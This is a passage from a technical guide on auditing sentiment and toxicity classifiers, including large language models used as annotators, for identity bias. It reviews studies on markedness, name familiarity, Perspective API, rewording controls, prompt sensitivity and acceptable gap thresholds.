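| Amazon | Templates from Czarnowska and colleagues, equally split between positive, neutral and negative | "It was a splendid show of [race] heritage" | 3,300 |
| NS-Prompts | Job descriptions from Wikipedia, all neutral | "A [race] cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics" | 48,840 |
| Regard | Statements about a person, of all three kinds | "[Person] was a pimp" | 5,555 |

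The researchers trained models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, to label sentences as negative, neutral or positive. They trained each model five times, which gave them a margin of error. In a second experiment, they asked six models, including Gemma and Qwen, for the sentiment of the Amazon sentences without training them for the task.

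Their bias figure compares each group's false positive rate (FPR) with the average over the groups:

FPR gap of a group = FPR of the group − mean FPR of all six groups

For the label "negative", a false positive is a positive or neutral sentence that the model labels negative. If this happens to 16% of the White sentences and 10% of the sentences about each of five other groups, the mean rate is 11%. Each group's gap is its rate minus that mean, which is +5 percentage points for White and −1 for the others. A second gap is calculated the same way for the label "positive". If a group's gap is above zero for "negative" and below zero for "positive", the model rates sentences about that group more negatively than the rest.

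On the Amazon set, most of the trained models wrongly labelled sentences that mentioned White identity as negative significantly more often than average, and all of them wrongly labelled these sentences as positive significantly less often. The gaps on the Regard set were similar but smaller. On the job descriptions, only the RoBERTa and Llama-2 models produced extra negative labels, but every model produced too few positive ones. The untrained models mostly showed the same pattern on the Amazon set, with wider margins of error.

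The shortage of positive labels is the more consistent result. White had the highest or lowest gap of the six groups in every comparison for "positive" and in 58% of those for "negative". If all groups were alike, White would be at one of these extremes about a third of the time by chance.

Kohankhaki and colleagues hypothesize that the models make more errors on "White cartoonist" because the phrase is so unusual, not because they are biased against white people. Two further tests support this. Like "white", "heterosexual" is a default that writers rarely state, and the models scored sentences with heterosexual terms harshly too. They did the same for sentences with male terms, though the effect was significant less often.

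However, sentences about African Americans often got the same harsh readings as those about White people, and in several models the gaps for the two groups were closely matched. Markedness can't explain the African American gaps, because writers do name African Americans as a group. Treating one group's gap as real bias and the other's as an artefact therefore requires evidence beyond the gaps themselves. The number of sentences per group also suggests that White had only one adjective, against three for American Indian. Writers tend to use the word "White" when race is the subject, often in an argument, so the models may have learned a negative association with that word, which would produce the same gap even if rarity had no effect.

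Several findings would count against the hypothesis:

- The gap persists in a language model trained from scratch on text that names every group equally often. This would be the decisive test, but it is expensive, and Kohankhaki and colleagues leave it to future work.
- "A CEO" gets as many wrong negative labels as "a White CEO". Naming the default would then make no difference.
- Harmless descriptions that writers rarely use, such as "right-handed", don't increase the errors. Rarity alone would then be too weak a cause, and a bad association with "White" would be more likely.
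- The same gap appears when the tester knows people's race from records and the text doesn't state it. Kohankhaki and colleagues cite two studies with such records that did not show the pattern, but one of them is about chest X-rays.

The effect may also be shrinking. Averaged over the three sets, the difference between the highest and lowest gaps for "negative" was 0.207 in Llama-2-13B and 0.020 in the newer Llama-3-8B. But all the models date from 2024 or earlier, so a developer would still need to test current ones.

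Whatever its cause, a low score for the default term can hide a bias, because the phone maker uses the default term as its baseline. Suppose its model gives these invented scores:

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| My colleague returned the headphones | 0.30 |
| My left-handed colleague returned the headphones | 0.29 |
| My hearing colleague returned the headphones | 0.22 |
| My deaf colleague returned the headphones | 0.20 |

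The gap between "deaf" and "hearing" is −0.02, well within a bias threshold of 0.05. The gap between "deaf" and the plain sentence is −0.10, twice the threshold. Adding "left-handed" to the plain sentence lowers the score by only 0.01, while adding "hearing" lowers it by 0.08, so "hearing" is a poor baseline here. The plain sentence is closer to customers' mail, but it isn't a pure baseline either, because "my colleague" can also refer to a deaf person, so the company should report both gaps.

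### Names the model has rarely seen

A first name raises a similar problem, because names common in one group may be rare in the text a model learned from. Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, examined this in a sentiment model for tweets that users were downloading more than four million times a month. Starting from 8,891 random English tweets, they had a program find people's names and replace them with common names from other countries, keeping the gender. Each tweet got 50 random versions per country. The next table gives the change in the number of tweets with each label, compared with the originals, for some of the countries:

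| Names from | Labelled negative | Labelled positive |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +5.4% | −4.6% |
| United States | +5.0% | −4.9% |
| India | +7.9% | −4.4% |
| France | +7.7% | −4.0% |
| Spain | +6.0% | −6.5% |
| Poland | +3.4% | −6.3% |
| Morocco | +4.2% | −5.2% |

Swapping in names from any country, even the US, led to more negative labels. Barriere and Cifuentes think the swap itself is responsible, since a random name fits a tweet less well than the original. A tester who tried only Indian names would have reported a 7.9% rise in negative labels, but most of that rise also occurs with British names, so only the remaining 2.5 percentage points could be related to India.

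The paper concludes that the classifiers disfavour names from less Westernised countries. The evidence for sentiment is mixed, because Moroccan names added fewer negative labels than British or French ones. The evidence is stronger for a related emotion detection model, where Moroccan names increased the number of tweets labelled "anger" by 60%. The order was reversed in a hate speech model, where British names increased the number of tweets labelled as hate by 23.5% and Moroccan names increased it by 2%.

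To find out whether unfamiliarity lowers the score, Barriere and Cifuentes used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. They hid each word in turn and had the model estimate its probability from the rest of the sentence. In its logarithmic form, the perplexity of a sentence is

log-perplexity = −(sum over all words of log P(word | rest of the sentence))

A name with a probability of 1 in 100 adds 4.6 to this sum, and a name with a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds 9.2. The researchers then correlated perplexity with the model's output among versions of the same tweet, which differ in little but the name, because different tweets also vary in grammar and topic. Across different English tweets, the model's output was slightly less negative for unexpected ones (a correlation of −0.11). Among versions of the same tweet, less expected names made the output more negative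 (0.11) and less positive (−0.14).

Unfamiliarity therefore seems to lower sentiment slightly. With a correlation of −0.14, perplexity accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the positive probability (0.14² ≈ 0.02). The correlation was strongest among names from English-speaking countries, at −0.18 for British names. Unexpected British names tend to score lower than expected ones even though both belong to the same group, which is good evidence that familiarity has an effect separate from identity.

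To control for familiarity, the phone maker could compare names that are about equally familiar. It could calculate the perplexity of its name sentences with a freely available language model, or use counts of how often each name appears in English text. It would then pair an unusual name from the majority with an equally unusual one from the minority. If the gap disappears, familiarity was probably the cause. The tester should still leave out the names of well-known footballers and politicians.

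### The dispute over "DeShawn"

A month after building the small biased sentiment model, Robyn Speer tried similar sentences on Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. ConceptNet's *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google* reports that Perspective rated "Hello, my name is Emily" 4% likely to be toxic, and the same sentence with "Shaniqua", "Jamel" or "DeShawn" 21% likely.

The Perspective team told Speer that the system had no inherent bias against non-white names. The team attributed the higher scores to out-of-vocabulary words, which are words missing from a model's fixed word list. Models with such a list often treat all missing words alike because they have learned nothing about them. The names typical of white Americans were all on Perspective's list.

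A tester could check this explanation with an invented name such as "Blorvan", or with a rare white name. If the team is right, both should score about 21%. Speer gives a single figure for the three names, which is consistent with the explanation. But the explanation can't account for Speer's other examples. "Let's go get Italian food" scored 9% and the Mexican version 29%. "Christianity is a major world religion" scored 37% and the same sentence about Islam 66%. "Mexican" and "Islam" are too common to be missing from the list.

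If the team was right about the names, though, the model had not learned to associate them with abuse, and it might treat the Finnish name Veikko no better than DeShawn. To fix this, the developer would need to add names to the list or replace every name with a neutral placeholder. Retraining on friendlier texts about Black people would achieve little.

None of this helps DeShawn, whose harmless message still gets five times Emily's score. The word list is also not neutral if it includes all the names typical of white Americans but omits many typical of Black Americans. A requirement like the phone maker's is about what the model does to customers, so a gap counts as a failure even if a short word list causes it. The company should therefore use ordinary names at their ordinary frequency to decide whether a model passes. It should also compare equally familiar names to help work out how to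 fix the model.

The team later changed its online demonstration to label texts below a certain score "not toxic". According to ConceptNet, the model itself stayed essentially the same. Such a change hides small differences in score from anyone who sees only the label.

Outsiders can rarely settle such disputes. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, which Google will shut down on 31 December 2026. They conclude that researchers could measure its biases but not explain them, because Google never documented who labelled the training comments or under what instructions. Unfamiliar words don't always raise a toxicity score. In one of the paper's examples, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

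Their review also contains two technical causes of false readings:

- Google retrained Perspective without announcing every update. When other researchers scored a well-known collection of texts again, about 10,000 had changed from toxic to harmless and only 232 had changed the other way. If a tester had scored the "Christian" sentences before such an update and the "Muslim" ones after it, the update would have looked like religious bias. Both versions of a pair should go through the model in the same session.
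- Perspective read only the first 501 characters of a text, which its published documentation did not mention. An identity term further down could not affect the score, so a test on long messages would have found a gap of zero. Moving the term to the first line would reveal this.

### Comparing the swap with a harmless rewording

Some models change their answers after almost any edit. Yang and colleagues demonstrated this with 919 medical exam questions, each describing a patient and offering four answers, after excluding questions in which gender matters to the diagnosis. When they swapped all the gender words, a version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions. When they kept the gender and had another language model reword one sentence of each question, it changed its answer to 14.1%. The difference, about 137 questions against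 130, is well within the range of chance. Without the rewording test, the first result would have looked like serious gender bias.

The result depends on the model. A larger version, with 70 billion parameters, changed its answer in 7.4% of cases after the gender swap and in 6.0% after the rewording. This difference was statistically significant, so the gender swap affected the larger model slightly more than a harmless edit did, although it changed its answers less often overall than the smaller version.

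For a fair comparison, the rewording has to change about as much text as the swap. In a separate test with a Llama model, rewordings that changed 5% of the text flipped 6% of the answers to one question, and rewordings that changed 60% flipped 14%. Comparing a one-word swap with a complete rewrite would therefore make the swap look harmless. Yang and colleagues gave the rewording model up to 50 attempts to match the size of each swap. In one message, where the swap changed a single word, the control changed "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".

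They compare the model's probabilities for each answer before and after an edit. A tester with a single sentiment score can do much the same:

excess = average over all texts of ( |s(swapped) − s(original)| − |s(reworded) − s(original)| )

If a swap moves the score by 0.06 on average and an equally small rewording moves it by 0.05, the excess is only 0.01.

Running the same text several times is a weaker control than rewording it, because it measures only the randomness in a language model's word choice and not how the model responds to an edit. Yang and colleagues tried both controls on 100 patient descriptions with three questions each. They swapped or removed the gender, or made the language more hesitant or more colourful. With two models, this gave 24 combinations of edit, question and model. The edit had more effect than repeated runs in 14 combinations, but it also had more effect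 than a rewording in only two of those 14. The two tests use different statistics, which may explain part of the drop.

A swap that causes no more flips than a rewording doesn't clear the model, because a flip rate ignores direction. Yang and colleagues show this with 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. They asked Qwen3-32B for each person's profession, and the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the rewording did. They also calculated a signed figure, which comes down to

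shift = average of direction × (output after the swap − output after the rewording)

where the direction is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male. The output is the log-odds of "professor", the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "nurse". The shift was about −0.5. For a biography on the borderline, this would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. Few biographies were near the borderline, so few answers flipped, but the push was always towards the stereotype on average.

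The paper's results without a signed test are harder to interpret. In a set of 70 imaginary decisions about people, changing the person from white to Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 in a Llama model, but none of the 14 changes of gender, race or age had an effect significantly different from that of a rewording. These tests measured only the size of the change, not its direction, so they can't show that a consistent shift in favour of one group is just noise. Yang and colleagues treat such results as a failure to distinguish an identity effect from a wording effect, not as proof that the model is unbiased. They also warn that a rewording can subtly change the meaning, which makes the control too strict.

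A consistent shift in one direction after an identity swap also doesn't prove bias without a control. When the researchers repeated an older study of pain treatment with GPT-2, harmless rewordings significantly shifted the probability of refusing treatment in all 28 comparisons. The signed gap after an identity swap therefore needs to be compared with the signed gap after a harmless rewording.

The phone maker already has much of what it needs for this, because it wrote each of its 30 templates in three wordings. Both sentences in a pair use the same wording apart from the identity term, so the effect of the wording largely cancels out. If "Muslim" scores below "Christian" by a similar amount in all three versions, general instability is an unlikely cause. The company still needs some one-word rewordings to estimate the noise, because its three versions differ by more than one word.

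If swapping the identity term flips as many labels as rewording the message, the problem is the model's general sensitivity to trivial edits. A model that changes its label for one message in seven after such an edit is unreliable for every customer, whatever group the message mentions.

### Symptoms and controls

| Symptom | Likely cause | Control to run |
|---|---|---|
| The default term ("White", "hearing") scores as low as the others | Markedness, or a bad association with that word | The same sentence with no group, and one with a harmless adjective |
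| Rare names score low in every group | Unfamiliarity | Equally familiar names from each group |
| Several unrelated names get the same low score | Words missing from the model's list | An invented name |
| Many labels flip, in both directions | General instability | Rewordings of the same size, and repeated runs if the output is random |
| The gap comes from a handful of pairs | Badly built pairs | Reading those pairs |
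| A whole batch of scores shifts | An update to the model | Both versions of every pair in one session |
| Swaps never change the score of long texts | The model reads only the beginning | The identity term moved to the first line |
| The gap keeps its direction and size under all these controls | A reaction to the group | None: record it as bias |

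## Testing large language models that label sentiment

Instead of training a sentiment model, a company can send each message to a general language model with a prompt such as "Label this message positive, neutral or negative". The language model is then the system being tested, whereas Kardkovács and colleagues used language models to write test sentences. The phone maker can keep its terms, templates and controls, but it has to run them differently because the labels now depend on the wording of the prompt, can vary between runs and may come from a different model next year.

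### The prompt is part of the system

The company should test the exact prompt it will use for customers, including the examples, the order of labels and the number of messages per request. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested how well language models judged whether texts were positive or negative about 30 topics. The models' accuracy changed with each of the following: the instruction, the context, the answer keys, the order of the options and the wording of an assigned persona. The size of these changes differed between model families.

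The order of the questions can also affect a model's answers. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, asked nine models ten questions about each of 70 social media comments, starting with its sentiment and ending with whether it was hate speech. They then reversed most of the order. Four models (Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B) became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up to the next more hateful answer fell by almost half. The other five, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, showed no significant change.

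A prompt that makes a model stricter doesn't necessarily widen the score gap between paired texts, because both texts get the same prompt. In their audit of bias toward politicians, countries and companies, Elbouanani and colleagues tried four prompts, with or without worked examples and with either words or numbers as labels. The direction of the biases stayed the same across all four. Worked examples and number labels made the models more accurate but also slightly increased the measured bias, so the most accurate prompt may not be the fairest.

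The phone maker could therefore run the full test with its real prompt and a smaller test with three or four variants of that prompt. If it rewrites the prompt to close one gap, it needs to test all 20 terms again. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), which covers GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.1 8B, concludes that giving a model a persona redistributes bias instead of reducing it.

### Coarse labels and changing answers

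A language model may return only a label, which can stay the same despite a large gap in the underlying scores. Some services also return the label probabilities, which the company can convert into a score. If a service doesn't, finer labels help. Sachdeva and Boudol's sentiment question has five possible answers, from "strongly negative" to "strongly positive". The models used these answers in a consistent order, but didn't do so for the questions about violence and genocide. If the answers count as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, a mean gap of −0.05 means that, on balance, one message in ten drops by one step. But the company would have to use the five-label prompt for its customers too, or it would be testing a different system from the one they use.

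A language model can also give different answers to the same message. Most models pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of 0 the model should always pick the most likely word, but some variation remains. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs at this setting, and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. One-word labels probably vary less than these longer answers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the probabilities models assign to words hardly vary when they are near 0 or 1, but vary significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. Borderline labels are therefore the most likely to change by chance, and they are also the easiest for an identity term to flip.

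Some newer models don't allow a temperature of 0. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the setting when used through Amazon's cloud service. The routing service OpenRouter ignores the setting for Claude Opus 4.7, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. Ignoring the setting is worse for a tester than returning an error, because the program runs normally and the tester believes the randomness is off.

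Running each text only once can be misleading. If a model labels a borderline message "positive" in 70% of runs, two runs of the same text will disagree in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases. A tester who ran each text in a pair once would count these disagreements as label flips, even though the identity term had no effect. It is better to run each text several times and compare the shares of positive labels. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026), an audit of stereotypes, collected ten valid answers per prompt and varied the order of the options. The company's rewordings are still needed alongside repeated runs.

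### Refusals and replaced models

A language model may refuse to label a message, particularly one that contains insults or sensitive topics. Suppose the phone maker's model labels 90 of 100 "Christian" messages positive. It refuses ten of the matching "Muslim" messages and labels 81 of the remaining 90 positive. The positive rate among valid answers is 90% for both groups, so the gap is zero, even though ten "Muslim" messages got no label. The company should count refusals and unusable answers separately for each term, as *From Language to Country to Valence* does for each prompt.

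The test software has to recognise when a model refuses to label a text. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that a declined request returns the normal success code with a note that the model refused. A program that checks only for error codes could record the refusal as an empty label.

The same document shows how an unchanged prompt can produce different behaviour after an upgrade. If a request doesn't specify a reasoning effort level, Claude Opus 5 defaults to "high" and Claude Opus 5.5 to "medium". Model names can also be ambiguous. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, a request for "gpt-5.6" goes to "gpt-5.6-sol". The company should record the full model name, the date, all settings, the prompt and the raw answers. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends such logs. It also suggests considering a downloadable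 model where reproducibility matters most, since a provider can't alter or withdraw a copy that the company runs itself.

Providers sometimes withdraw hosted models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but warns that preview models may get as little as two weeks. On 11 December 2026, OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 versions of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. All three appear in one of the largest studies of identity effects in text ratings, from March 2026.

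### Names and dialect in 19 models

Petter Törnberg's *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* collected more than four million yes-or-no judgments from 19 models built by nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China.

In the first experiment, the models read short self-introductions that differed only in the first name. After the name, one of them continues, "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Törnberg used 40 names for each of five groups (Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and asked the models 39 questions, such as whether the person was intelligent or angry. The gap is the share of "yes" answers for the minority names minus the share for the White names.

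The second experiment compared standard American English with African American English. Törnberg took 15 introductions and 20 frustrated or confrontational messages, and made a second version of each with features such as "ain't" and "he late" for "he is late". The models judged anger and toxicity in the messages, and 14 other qualities in the introductions.

| Question | What changed | Mean gap | Models with a gap in this direction | Models with a significant gap |
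|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | Dialect | +0.153 | 19 of 19 | 9 |
| Toxic | Dialect | +0.091 | 18 of 19 | Not stated |
| Angry | Arab name | −0.024 | 18 of 19 | 3 |
| Aggressive | Black name | +0.012 | 18 of 19 | 1 |
| Professional tone | Dialect | −0.774 | 19 of 19 | 19 |
| Intelligent | Dialect | −0.179 | 16 of 19 | 11 |
| Intelligent | Asian name | +0.043 | 17 of 19 | 4 |
| Self-disciplined | Black name | −0.060 | 18 of 19 | 7 |
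| Hireable | Arab name | +0.076 | 19 of 19 | 12 |

None of the questions was about sentiment itself, but the first four rows come closest, because anger, toxicity and aggression concern hostility, which a sentiment model should also detect. The dialect gap for anger means the models labeled about 15 more messages in every hundred as angry when the messages were in African American English. That would matter to the phone maker, whose model might mistake a mild complaint for a furious one. The gap for professional tone is much larger, but it does not measure sentiment, since someone can praise a phone in any tone.

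Names produce only small gaps on the questions closest to sentiment. Arab names made models rate a text as slightly less angry, contrary to the usual stereotype. Of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and minority group, 116 showed a significant effect after correction for the number of tests. The models rated the same texts and probably learned from much of the same web material, so agreement between 18 of 19 models is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent.

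The dialect result is stronger, though it rests on only 20 pairs of messages, all confrontational to begin with. One of the added dialect features is "real" as an intensifier, as in "real tired", which could make a message angrier if the standard version had no equally strong word. The models also received ten texts at a time, in a random mix of the two dialects. The title of *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* suggests that this could enlarge the gap. A company that submits messages one by one should test its model the same way.

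The two experiments gave opposite results on hiring. All 19 models were more likely to call people with Arab or Black names hireable, but all were less likely to do so when the text was in African American English (a mean gap of −0.305). Törnberg suggests that developers have trained their models against bias about names, which auditors can easily see, and have overcorrected. The study can't confirm this because it didn't compare models before and after such training. Either way, a tester who used only names would have missed the bias against African American English.

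Models can also pick up on dialect outside the United States. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested whether models associate words from Straattaal, a Dutch youth variety, with names typical of people with a migration background. All seven models did, and the association was strongest in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. This shows that a model can infer an author's likely background from a few words, though the association is not a negative judgment.

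Missing answers weaken Törnberg's study. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable answers to only 69.6% of the requests about names, and the three Gemini models to between 75% and 80% of those about dialect. Törnberg attributes the missing answers about names to safety filters in one place and to problems with the answer format in another. If refusals depended on the name, the gaps measured for those models would be unreliable.

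### An audit with 1.9 billion data points

Elbouanani and colleagues tested many more names, but the names belong to politicians, countries and companies. They used 984 politicians, 228 countries and territories, and 1,200 companies, with four tasks for each kind of name. One task was always to judge the sentiment towards the name, and the others included rating leadership and financial risk. They ran every sentence with every suitable name in English, Chinese and Russian, on 16 downloadable models and with the four prompts:

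(984 × 4,150 + 228 × 4,050 + 1,200 × 4,100) × 3 × 16 × 4 = 1,905,984,000

The second number in each product is the number of sentences for that kind of name. In the sentiment tasks, the sentences GPT-5.1 wrote gave much the same results as real text, with correlations of at least 0.70 for all seven models in the full comparison. The correlation was as low as 0.57 for statements from a fact-checking collection, so similar results in one task don't guarantee similar results in another.

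| Names | Group averages | Highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | Centre to left +0.040, right and far right −0.052; women +0.075, men −0.019 | Jacinda Ardern +0.55, Donald Trump −0.87 |
| Countries | Western industrialised countries +0.277, Global South −0.053 | Sweden +0.62, North Korea −1.26 |
| Companies | Western +0.045, Global South −0.023 | Google +0.82, PDVSA (Venezuela's state oil company) −0.59 |

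These scores combine all four tasks, which can hide differences between tasks. Israel's score, for example, averaged +0.149 in three tasks and −0.427 in the fourth, which was about breaches of international law.

The gender gap among politicians could partly reflect politics, because the women on the list are further to the left than the men. Right-wing and far-right politicians make up 17% of the women and 30% of the men. Since the political camps differ by 0.092, this would account for roughly 0.012 of the 0.094 gender gap, so politics would not explain most of the gap.

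Elbouanani and colleagues also report that larger models are more biased than smaller ones (an average unsigned score of 0.105 against 0.076) and that English prompts produce more bias than Chinese or Russian ones (0.203 against 0.085 and 0.088). Because the scores are in standard deviations, they rise when a model rates the same names more favorably in sentence after sentence, even if the differences are tiny. Larger models and English prompts therefore produce more consistent differences between names, but not necessarily larger ones.

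The direction of the preferences was the same in all three languages. Prompting in Chinese or Russian didn't produce a preference for names from that language, and in both cases the scores were slightly lower than with English prompts. A company can't assume that switching to Chinese prompts removes a preference for Western names.

The evidence on instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow prompts, is weaker. The paper gives an average bias of 0.346 for models with this training and 0.432 for those without. But it gives the same two numbers for how much the results differ between languages, so one comparison may contain an error. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found that reinforcement learning, a common later stage, improved a model's answers overall but increased the differences in quality between demographic groups.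 The two findings are compatible because Demir and colleagues studied a different stage of training and measured race and gender bias in open-ended answers. A developer therefore can't assume that further training has removed a bias.

### Politicians and companies as identities

A politician's name refers to one person with a public record, whereas an identity term like "Muslim" or "deaf" refers to a group. A low score for Donald Trump is therefore not evidence about how a model treats Republicans, let alone men. Company names don't refer to people. Countries are closer to the groups on the phone maker's list, since a model that gives "Algeria" a low score may do the same to "my Algerian neighbour", but the audit didn't test such sentences.

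Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that the differences may reflect the models' knowledge of the world rather than unfairness. How far this excuses a gap depends on the task. An analyst rating a company's financial risk may reasonably consider its history. A sentiment model should report the attitude in the text, and the researchers wrote their sentences so that the correct label was the same for every name. If a sentence praises a company's phones, the model shouldn't score it lower because the company is TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima nuclear plant at the time of the disaster. Such a gap is a misreading of the text that can distort a poll or an investment decision, but it isn't discrimination against a group of people.

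In *How Stable are LLM Bias Judgments?*, Maab, Hassan and Haider show that the result of an identity-term test can depend heavily on what the model is asked. They replaced the people and groups in news sentences with pronouns or vague descriptions and asked a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters about both versions. The model changed its answer in 4.4% of cases when asked whether a sentence was biased, but in 24.7% when asked whether it was left-wing, centrist or right-wing. Many of the changes in political label may be legitimate, because a name such as "Biden" is a clue to the politics of a sentence.

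The phone maker could use the audit's method for rival brands to check accuracy, but it shouldn't count the results towards its religion or disability terms. It could also hide names from the model. When Elbouanani and colleagues replaced each name with "X", accuracy didn't change significantly in their tasks.

### Separating strictness from a reaction to a group

Some models rate every text more harshly than others do. A company that compares two models, or a model with human readers, could mistake this strictness for bias. Sachdeva and Boudol separate strictness from bias with a Rasch model, a statistical method that examiners use to adjust for strict and lenient markers. Their data come from a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated using the same ten questions.

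For any two neighbouring answers to a question, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the method assumes that

log(P(more hateful answer) ÷ P(less hateful answer)) = θ − δ − α − τ − β

- θ is how hateful the comment is.
- δ is how much it takes to get a "hateful" answer to this question. It is higher for the question about genocide than for the one about sentiment.
- α is the rater's severity. The word is misleading here, because a rater with a higher α is less ready to choose the more hateful answer.
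- τ is the step between the two answers.
- β is the rater's additional reaction to the group that the comment targets.

The researchers fixed θ and δ at the values from the human ratings and estimated the other parameters from the models' ratings. If two answers are equally likely and a rater's α drops by 0.7, the more hateful one becomes twice as likely as the other (e^0.7 ≈ 2), whichever group the comment is about. A 0.7 drop in β for comments about Muslims has the same effect, but only on those comments.

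All nine models had a lower α than the median human rater, meaning they more readily labeled comments hateful. Their values ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. The group reactions come from the models' ratings of 5,990 comments, each with one clear target according to most of its human raters. β differed significantly from zero in 82 of the 126 combinations of nine models and 14 groups. Every model labeled comments about Muslims hateful more readily than expected, and most did so less readily than expected for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the less capable models did so more readily than expected, and the more capable ones generally less readily.

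"Expected" means compared with the human raters, who may have biases of their own. If they underestimated hostility to Muslims, a model that judged it correctly would also get a negative β. The study also didn't use counterfactual pairs of comments, and β combines all ten questions, so the study doesn't show how much the sentiment answers alone depended on the group.

With counterfactual pairs, severity is less of a problem. If the two texts express the same opinion, then θ, δ, α and τ are the same for both, and subtracting one equation from the other leaves only the group reactions:

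log-odds("Muslim" text) − log-odds("Christian" text) = β(Christian) − β(Muslim)

The phone maker needs to separate the model's reaction to a group from differences in the messages' actual sentiment when it tests real messages that it can't pair. A simple way to do this is to compare four averages. Suppose human readers score messages that mention deaf people at 0.10 on average and all other messages at 0.30, while the model scores them at 0.00 and 0.25. The human readers' gap is −0.20, perhaps because the phones work badly with hearing aids, and the model's gap is −0.25. The model scores messages that mention deaf people 0.10 lower than the human readers do, but it also scores other messages 0.05 lower, so only the remaining −0.05 could be a reaction to the group.

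### Which models the findings cover

Results for models from the second half of 2026 are scarce, and none of the larger audits includes one.

| Study | Models | What they rated |
|---|---|---|
| Törnberg | 19, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick | People and messages, with names or dialect changed |
| Elbouanani and colleagues | 16 downloadable models released from December 2023 to April 2025, mostly Llama and Qwen | Sentences about politicians, countries and companies |
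| Sachdeva and Boudol | Nine, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hateful and harmless comments about 14 groups |

*AltRA-Test* (2026), a related study, examined whether language models could stand in for people who rate the safety of chatbot conversations. The newest models it tested, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, passed when the researchers drew human raters from the whole pool, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much smaller Gemma-3-12B. When the researchers tested 13 groups of raters separately, by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. Because the study grouped the people doing the rating rather than people mentioned in a text, these results are not evidence of a score gap. They do mean that a developer who checks a model's labels against human ones should look at the agreement with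 each group of raters.

GPT-6 Luna is newer still and rated almost all places alike in *Seeing Is Locating*, but ratings of places are little evidence of how a model will label customer mail. A developer who wants to use a model such as Claude Opus 5.5 therefore can't rely on published figures. Before switching, the developer should run the same sentences and prompt through the old and new models during the notice period, while both are still available.

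## Choosing how large a gap to accept

The bias threshold of 0.05 in the examples so far was an assumption. The right threshold can't be calculated from the model alone, because it depends on how much unequal treatment the company is prepared to defend. Developers often publish descriptions of a model's biases but seldom state how large a gap would have stopped the release. For example, the description page of the DistilBERT sentiment model shows the difference in scores between "France" and "Afghanistan" and includes advice to probe the model for bias, but it gives no maximum acceptable gap.

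A company therefore needs its own reason for the size of gap it accepts. It can require a gap of zero, adopt a conventional threshold, compare the model with an earlier one, work out how a gap affects customers, ask the people affected, or follow the law.

### A gap of zero

If a careful reader would think both writers hold the same opinion, nothing justifies a difference in score, and any threshold above zero permits some unjustified difference. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who tested German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models, likewise hold that an unbiased model's score would not change when the group changes. A threshold of zero also means nobody can suspect the company of choosing it to fit the results.

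A threshold of zero would reject every model that computes its score from all the words, because such a model will almost never give two different texts exactly the same score. Even "left-handed" changed the score by 0.01 in the invented example about headphones. The rejected models would include those whose differences never change a customer's letter.

The company could reduce the gap to zero by replacing every term on its list with a placeholder before the model reads the message. But unlisted terms would still affect the score, as they did in Google's model after "gay" no longer did, and the model couldn't take a listed term into account even when it should. Zero is a sensible release condition only for a system built this way, because any gap for a listed term would mean a bug in the placeholder program, while for other models zero is a goal.

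### Conventional figures

The best-known conventional figure is the four-fifths rule from American hiring. It appears in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes the guidelines' history. If a group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disproportionate effect on that group. For example, an employer who hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women has a ratio of 0.70, which is below the threshold. This does not by itself make the procedure unlawful, because the employer can defend it by showing that it is related to the job.

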